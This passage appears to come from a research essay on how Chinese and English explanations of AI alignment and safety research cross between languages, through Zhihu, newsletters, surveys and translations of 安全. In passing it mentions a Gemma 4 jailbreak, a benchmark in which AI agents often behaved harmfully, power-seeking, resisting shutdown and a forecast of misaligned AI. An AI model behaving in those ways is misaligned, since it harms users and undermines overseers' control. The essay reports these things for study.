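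The researchers coded whether each writer came across as an expert, as a person of good character or as someone like the reader, then used regression to relate this to likes, their measure of trust. Scientists who stressed their expertise got no detectable benefit in either the astronomy or the climate change section. Scientists who showed good character or common ground with readers tended to get more likes in astronomy, while in climate change only good character helped. For non-scientists, signs of expertise went with more likes in astronomy and fewer in climate change.

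Zheng Yang studied a more heated subject, genetically modified food, in *Deconstruction of the discourse authority of scientists in Chinese online science communication* (2021). Yang spent 219 hours observing that section of Zhihu between January 2018 and October 2019, and classified the writers of its 998 most-liked answers. Non-scientists wrote 618 (61.9%), scientists wrote 270 (27.1%), and the other 110 came from organisations or people whose background was unclear. Many of the non-scientists used jokes and folk sayings, or discussed policy, history and culture.

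Yang concludes that non-scientists had weakened scientists' authority on the site, but scientists' top answers got about 17% more likes each (about 2,328, against 1,985 for non-scientists). Non-scientists received more likes in total (1,226,769 against 628,481) because they wrote more of the top answers, which may simply mean that more non-scientists were writing.

Neither study's findings apply directly to posts about AI papers. People eat and argue about genetically modified food, and about 41% of the Chinese public opposed it in 2016. An explanation of attention heads attracts fewer readers, and more of them can check it. Both studies also looked only at popular answers, so they can't show what makes an answer fail. And people may like an answer because it's funny or because they agree with it.

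The categories don't fit well either. An engineer at a rival laboratory and the paper's author could both count as scientists, but only the author has both inside knowledge and a personal stake in the paper looking good. Nobody has tested how Zhihu readers weigh that knowledge against that stake.

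## Carrying explanations between Chinese and English in AI safety

Safety researchers who don't read Chinese rarely find Zhihu posts on their own. When they do read one, usually the author, an editor at Zhihu or an independent translator has chosen it and translated it into English. Translation software can now handle almost any page, so the bigger obstacle is knowing which pages are worth translating.

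### How a Chinese explanation gets into English

The original is easiest to trace when the author publishes in both languages. Zhao (2026), of Wuhan University, put the Chinese and English versions of a paper on safety terminology in one file, so readers can compare them.

Authors don't always write the same thing in both languages, though. In *Large Language Model Alignment*, Xiong (2023) starts from the well-known arguments that a system can be highly intelligent whatever its goals are, and that very different goals lead to similar intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources. Xiong concludes in the Chinese abstract that general intelligence must combine 智 (intelligence) with 善 (goodness), but the English abstract has "capability and alignment" instead. The Chinese abstract also explains 善 as value alignment, so the English keeps the technical meaning but drops the word for goodness.

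Some bilingual posts now rely on AI translation. A Chinese blogger's *Interpretations and Reflections on AI Alignment* has an English version credited to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In it, the blogger worries about China falling further behind "the imperialist colonial powers". The phrase was probably sarcastic in Chinese, but in English it reads as sincere party rhetoric.

Zhihu has an English-language outlet, Zhihu Frontier, which publishes on Substack and X. Its staff choose the posts and have an obvious interest in making the site look good. Its April 27, 2026 post, *From DeepSeek V4 to Kimi K2.6*, covered seven topics with excerpts from eight contributors. It didn't present any of them as a developer of the product they discussed, so English readers mostly got outsiders' opinions and test results.

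The newsletter links to a specific Zhihu answer for five of the topics but only to the question for the other two, so readers have to find the contributor's answer among all the replies. Even a direct link may not let readers check the original, since an attempt to compare one item with its Chinese source failed when Zhihu blocked access to the page.

Some losses are visible in the English alone. The newsletter quotes a contributor called toyama nao as writing that Kimi K2.6's cost per unit rose from 21 to 27, without giving the currency or explaining the unit. It also announces the release of DeepSeek V4 and then, in an excerpt about Nvidia's CUDA software, reports that V4 "has been delayed for months". That excerpt presumably predates the release, but the excerpts have no dates.

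Zhihu Frontier publishes technical explanations. In May 2026, its X account posted breakdowns of how DeepSeek V4 represents word positions and splits work between machines. It covers safety much less. Of the 12 weekly issues it published between January 11 and April 27, 2026, only one had a headline on a topic close to safety, a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) of Google's Gemma 4.

The best-known independent translator is Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who has run the newsletter ChinAI since 2018. In some issues he previews ten recent articles, links each title to the Chinese original and asks readers to vote on which he should translate next. Paying subscribers' votes count for more. To be chosen this way, an article has to appear in one of the sources Ding follows and then appeal to his readers.

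One of the ten articles in issue 365 reported the results of a safety benchmark for AI agents from CAICT, a government think tank. The two readers who voted in the public comments preferred articles on companion robots and on the political power of American AI companies. Other readers could vote by email, so the public votes don't show which article won.

None of the ten articles came from Zhihu. Ding has linked to a Zhihu column elsewhere, but it belonged to Leiphone, not to a paper's author. He does translate work on safety, and devoted *ChinAI Newsletter #14* to an essay on superintelligence by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang. In March 2026, his newsletter covered safety evaluations by CAICT, a government institute. Both the essay and the evaluations are quite different from a researcher explaining a paper.

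Other translators partly depend on Ding's choices. One volunteer has translated articles that Ding had only previewed, giving the original title, author, date and link. Writers who cover Chinese views on safety tend to choose prominent people. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* is about Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo, senior figures whose views might influence policy. A doctoral student who explains an alignment paper on Zhihu is much less likely to attract a translator.

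Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, makes its sources particularly easy to trace in its English newsletter, AI Safety in China. In a January 2025 item on a Chinese vice premier's speech at Davos, it linked to both English and Chinese sources and gave the speaker's name in Chinese characters, which an English reader can use to search for the original.

Machine translation lets readers choose which posts to read and see each one in full. But they have to notice any errors themselves, such as a sentence in Shaowei Liu's Kimi K2 answer that the software may have garbled. The software also won't flag jokes or political slogans.

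### Alignment researchers writing in Chinese

Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University is a natural place to look for author explanations of alignment research. It has produced a long survey of the field, a safety dataset called BeaverTails and a training method called Safe RLHF. Six web searches found no Zhihu posts by alignment authors. Four of the searches were about this group and one was about Concordia AI.

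The searches returned no other Zhihu pages either, so they are weak evidence about what is on the site. They also didn't cover Shanghai AI Laboratory, another major source of Chinese safety research. Someone with a Zhihu account could probably settle the question for these three organisations in an afternoon.

Yang's group also explained its work in Chinese at a national computational linguistics conference in Taiyuan in July 2024. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024) presented *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, a 21-page Chinese version of the alignment survey. They wrote it to be accessible to beginners and referred readers to the English version for more detail.

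The survey sets out four goals for an aligned system: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Ji and colleagues describe alignment as a cycle with two halves. In forward alignment, developers train a system to meet a set of requirements. In backward alignment, people test the system, govern its use and update the requirements for the next round of training.

English readers can get the content from the longer version. The Chinese text is still useful because it shows which words the group chose for ideas that already had English names. It also has named authors and page numbers, which avoids much of the trouble of confirming who wrote a Zhihu post. But it lacks a comment section where readers can question the authors.

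Other alignment researchers have published in Chinese. Xiong presented his survey at the same conference a year earlier. Yi and Xie published *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models* in a Chinese journal, with an English abstract, while at Microsoft Research Asia.

The nearest thing to a popular explanation by Yang's group is a Chinese article about its Safe RLHF project on the trade site EEPW. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, deal with the conflict between making a model helpful and keeping it harmless. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The Chinese survey explains the safe version as a constrained problem:

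maximise helpfulness, subject to the answers meeting a safety requirement.

The EEPW article connects this method to the team's earlier research on agents that learn under constraints. It also says that the team was releasing a first dataset of 10,000 entries and that people could apply for the full set. The article lists six of the paper's eight authors as team members, but it has no byline and refers to the team in the third person, so it could be a press article based on the team's material.

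English readers may be more likely to come across Chinese criticism of alignment. In *Value alignment is a pseudo-concept*, Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the Tencent Research Institute, argues that human values conflict and can't be reduced to a single measure. He also objects that a few American companies are writing values for everybody. He adds that people and AI influence each other, since AI is already changing what people value. He would replace alignment with deliberation among everyone affected.

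Zilan Qian chose this essay for her newsletter, had AI translate it and added footnotes where she disagreed. She said she doesn't work in the field and couldn't judge how fair the criticism was. The translation prompted another writer to publish a reply in English. But one reader had to ask Qian for a link to the original, and some of Wang's evidence is hard to trace. For example, he cites a Berkeley team that found 67 conflicting principles in the written rules Anthropic uses to train its models, but doesn't name the researchers or their paper.

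Wang claims that people working on alignment almost never discuss who has the authority to represent humanity. Ji and colleagues discussed this question in Chinese two years earlier. They cited research on whose views AI should follow, noted that values can differ greatly between cultures, and suggested social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences. Wang could reasonably reply that this hasn't changed what companies do. But someone who read only his essay in English would get a poor idea of what Chinese alignment researchers have written.

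### English work in Chinese: the case of *AI 2027*

Explanations seem to need less help moving from English to Chinese than from Chinese to English. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid progress towards superintelligence and a race between the United States and China. By April 4, less than a day after its release, a Zhihu user had posted a question asking for evaluations of it. The question drew at least 36 answers and 155,480 views.

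Some answers discussed alignment. One contributor, Hu Yiming, questioned the forecast's assumptions about how difficult alignment would be and warned about developing powerful AI behind closed doors. Others dismissed the forecast as "semi-science fiction", and many objected to its portrayal of China. Contributors also referred to Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei and other people prominent in the English-language debate.

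Researchers searched Chinese platforms for coverage and analysed nine examples, mainly from April 4 to 7, including the Zhihu question. The writers appeared to work from the English original, and many linked to it. The only full Chinese translation the researchers found was credited to Gemini 2.5 and had 105 views. Some writers evidently copied from one another, since several said the 71-page report had 76 pages.

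A Chinese translation was hardly necessary, because enough people could read the English to start a discussion in Chinese almost immediately. Few foreign safety researchers could read a Chinese forecast, so most would probably have to wait for someone like Ding or Qian to notice it. The Chinese survey fits this pattern, because its authors expected readers who wanted more detail to use the English version.

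*AI 2027* was a famous forecast with an obvious connection to China, whereas a technical alignment paper might get no discussion at all. Even the *AI 2027* coverage mostly had small audiences outside Zhihu. The imbalance may be shrinking in one respect, as some Chinese researchers now post in English on X. This helps foreigners follow those researchers, but not the discussions among Chinese readers.

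A widely republished article by the technology outlet 新智元 omitted every reference to China from the timeline of the *AI 2027* forecast. The researchers thought self-censorship was likely in such cases, but they couldn't tell whether the writer, an editor or an official was responsible. The *AI 2027* website remained accessible in China.

The closest thing to a cut in safety content was a partial upload on the video site Bilibili. A user posted the first four sections of a long interview with two of the forecast's authors and left out the rest, including sections on the race with China and on misalignment. The uploader may have wanted to avoid trouble or just a shorter video. A post on the developer site Juejin described both the misaligned AI and the race, under a title that called the forecast science fiction. The post had 24 views two weeks after the forecast came out.

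China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's goals for AI seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists. That is a good reason to expect them to be cautious about political subjects. None of these cases shows a platform removing a technical post about alignment, or an author softening one.

### Translating 安全 and other safety terms

The word most likely to confuse an English-speaking safety researcher is 安全 (ānquán), which means both safety and security. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* attributes this to the Chinese language not distinguishing the two. Zhao thinks Chinese writers can distinguish them, and proposes using 安保 for security and keeping 安全 for safety. He would not change the names of existing laws and standards.

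Zhao distinguishes safety, which concerns unintentional harm, from security, which concerns threats from an adversary. The distinction is useful even to someone who can't read the paper's Chinese half. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and a Chinese reader who sees 安全 in both names could miss the change.

Translating official documents from Chinese into English raises the same problem. The Chinese title of a national standard for generative AI contains 安全 twice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the first as "security" and the second as "safety" in its English version, *Cybersecurity Technology*. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from the Chinese standards committee TC260, has "safety" in its English title but calls for equal emphasis on "development and security".

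Even an organisation's name can change emphasis between languages. China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English. Its Chinese name, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives as 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The Chinese name puts development before safety and describes a research network instead of an association.

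安全 can also refer to the content a model produces. In the CAICT benchmark that Ding previewed, agents did reasonably well on "content security" but often behaved harmfully in other tests. China's content rules cover political material, so a good 安全 score might partly mean the model avoids forbidden subjects. Anyone comparing it with a foreign safety score needs to see the individual tests.

The Chinese alignment survey contains several other terms that a translation tool could get wrong:

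| Chinese term | Meaning in the survey | Possible mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| 对齐保证 | Alignment assurance: measuring how well aligned a system is | Alignment guarantee |
| 代理 | Agent (the survey also uses 智能体) | Proxy |
| 未对齐 | Misaligned | Not yet aligned |
| 可纠正性 | Corrigibility: not resisting shutdown or changes to goals | Correctability |
| 权利寻求 | Power-seeking, misprinted | Rights-seeking |

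"Alignment guarantee" is probably the most misleading of these terms, because it makes a set of tests sound like a promise. The last term is a mistake in the survey itself, which has 权利 (rights) where it should be 权力 (power). The two words sound identical, and Ji and colleagues use the correct one elsewhere. A translation tool might reproduce the error, and an English reader could then think the survey was about AI systems demanding rights.

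### A procedure for researchers who don't read Chinese

1. Search for the paper's English title together with 知乎 (Zhihu), 作者解读 (author explanation) or 如何评价 (the opening of an evaluation question). Search on Zhihu as well, since web search engines can miss its pages. For a wider search, use 人工智能对齐 (AI alignment) or 价值对齐 (value alignment), because 对齐 alone can also mean lining up text.

2. Find the authors' names in Chinese characters. Many Chinese names look the same in the Latin alphabet, so "Yaodong Yang" is a weaker search term than 杨耀东. A Chinese version of one of the authors' papers often has both forms. Then follow any summary or translation back to the original post, and check its writer and date against the paper.

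3. Run the important sentences through two translation tools. Where they disagree, compare the post with the English paper or look up the term. Murphy, in *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, provides a free spreadsheet of Chinese technical terms with English translations. For 安全, work out whether the writer is discussing accidents, attackers or forbidden content.

4. Cite the Chinese post itself, with the writer's name, the original title, the date and a link to the specific answer. Say who or what translated it, and keep a copy in case the writer edits or deletes the post.

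5. Email the author the exact English sentence you plan to publish and ask whether it is accurate. Most papers include an address, and an author who publishes in English can usually answer in English. A narrow question, such as which meaning of 安全 they intended, is easier to answer than a request to check a whole translation. If there is no reply, print the Chinese wording beside the English so that other readers can check it.
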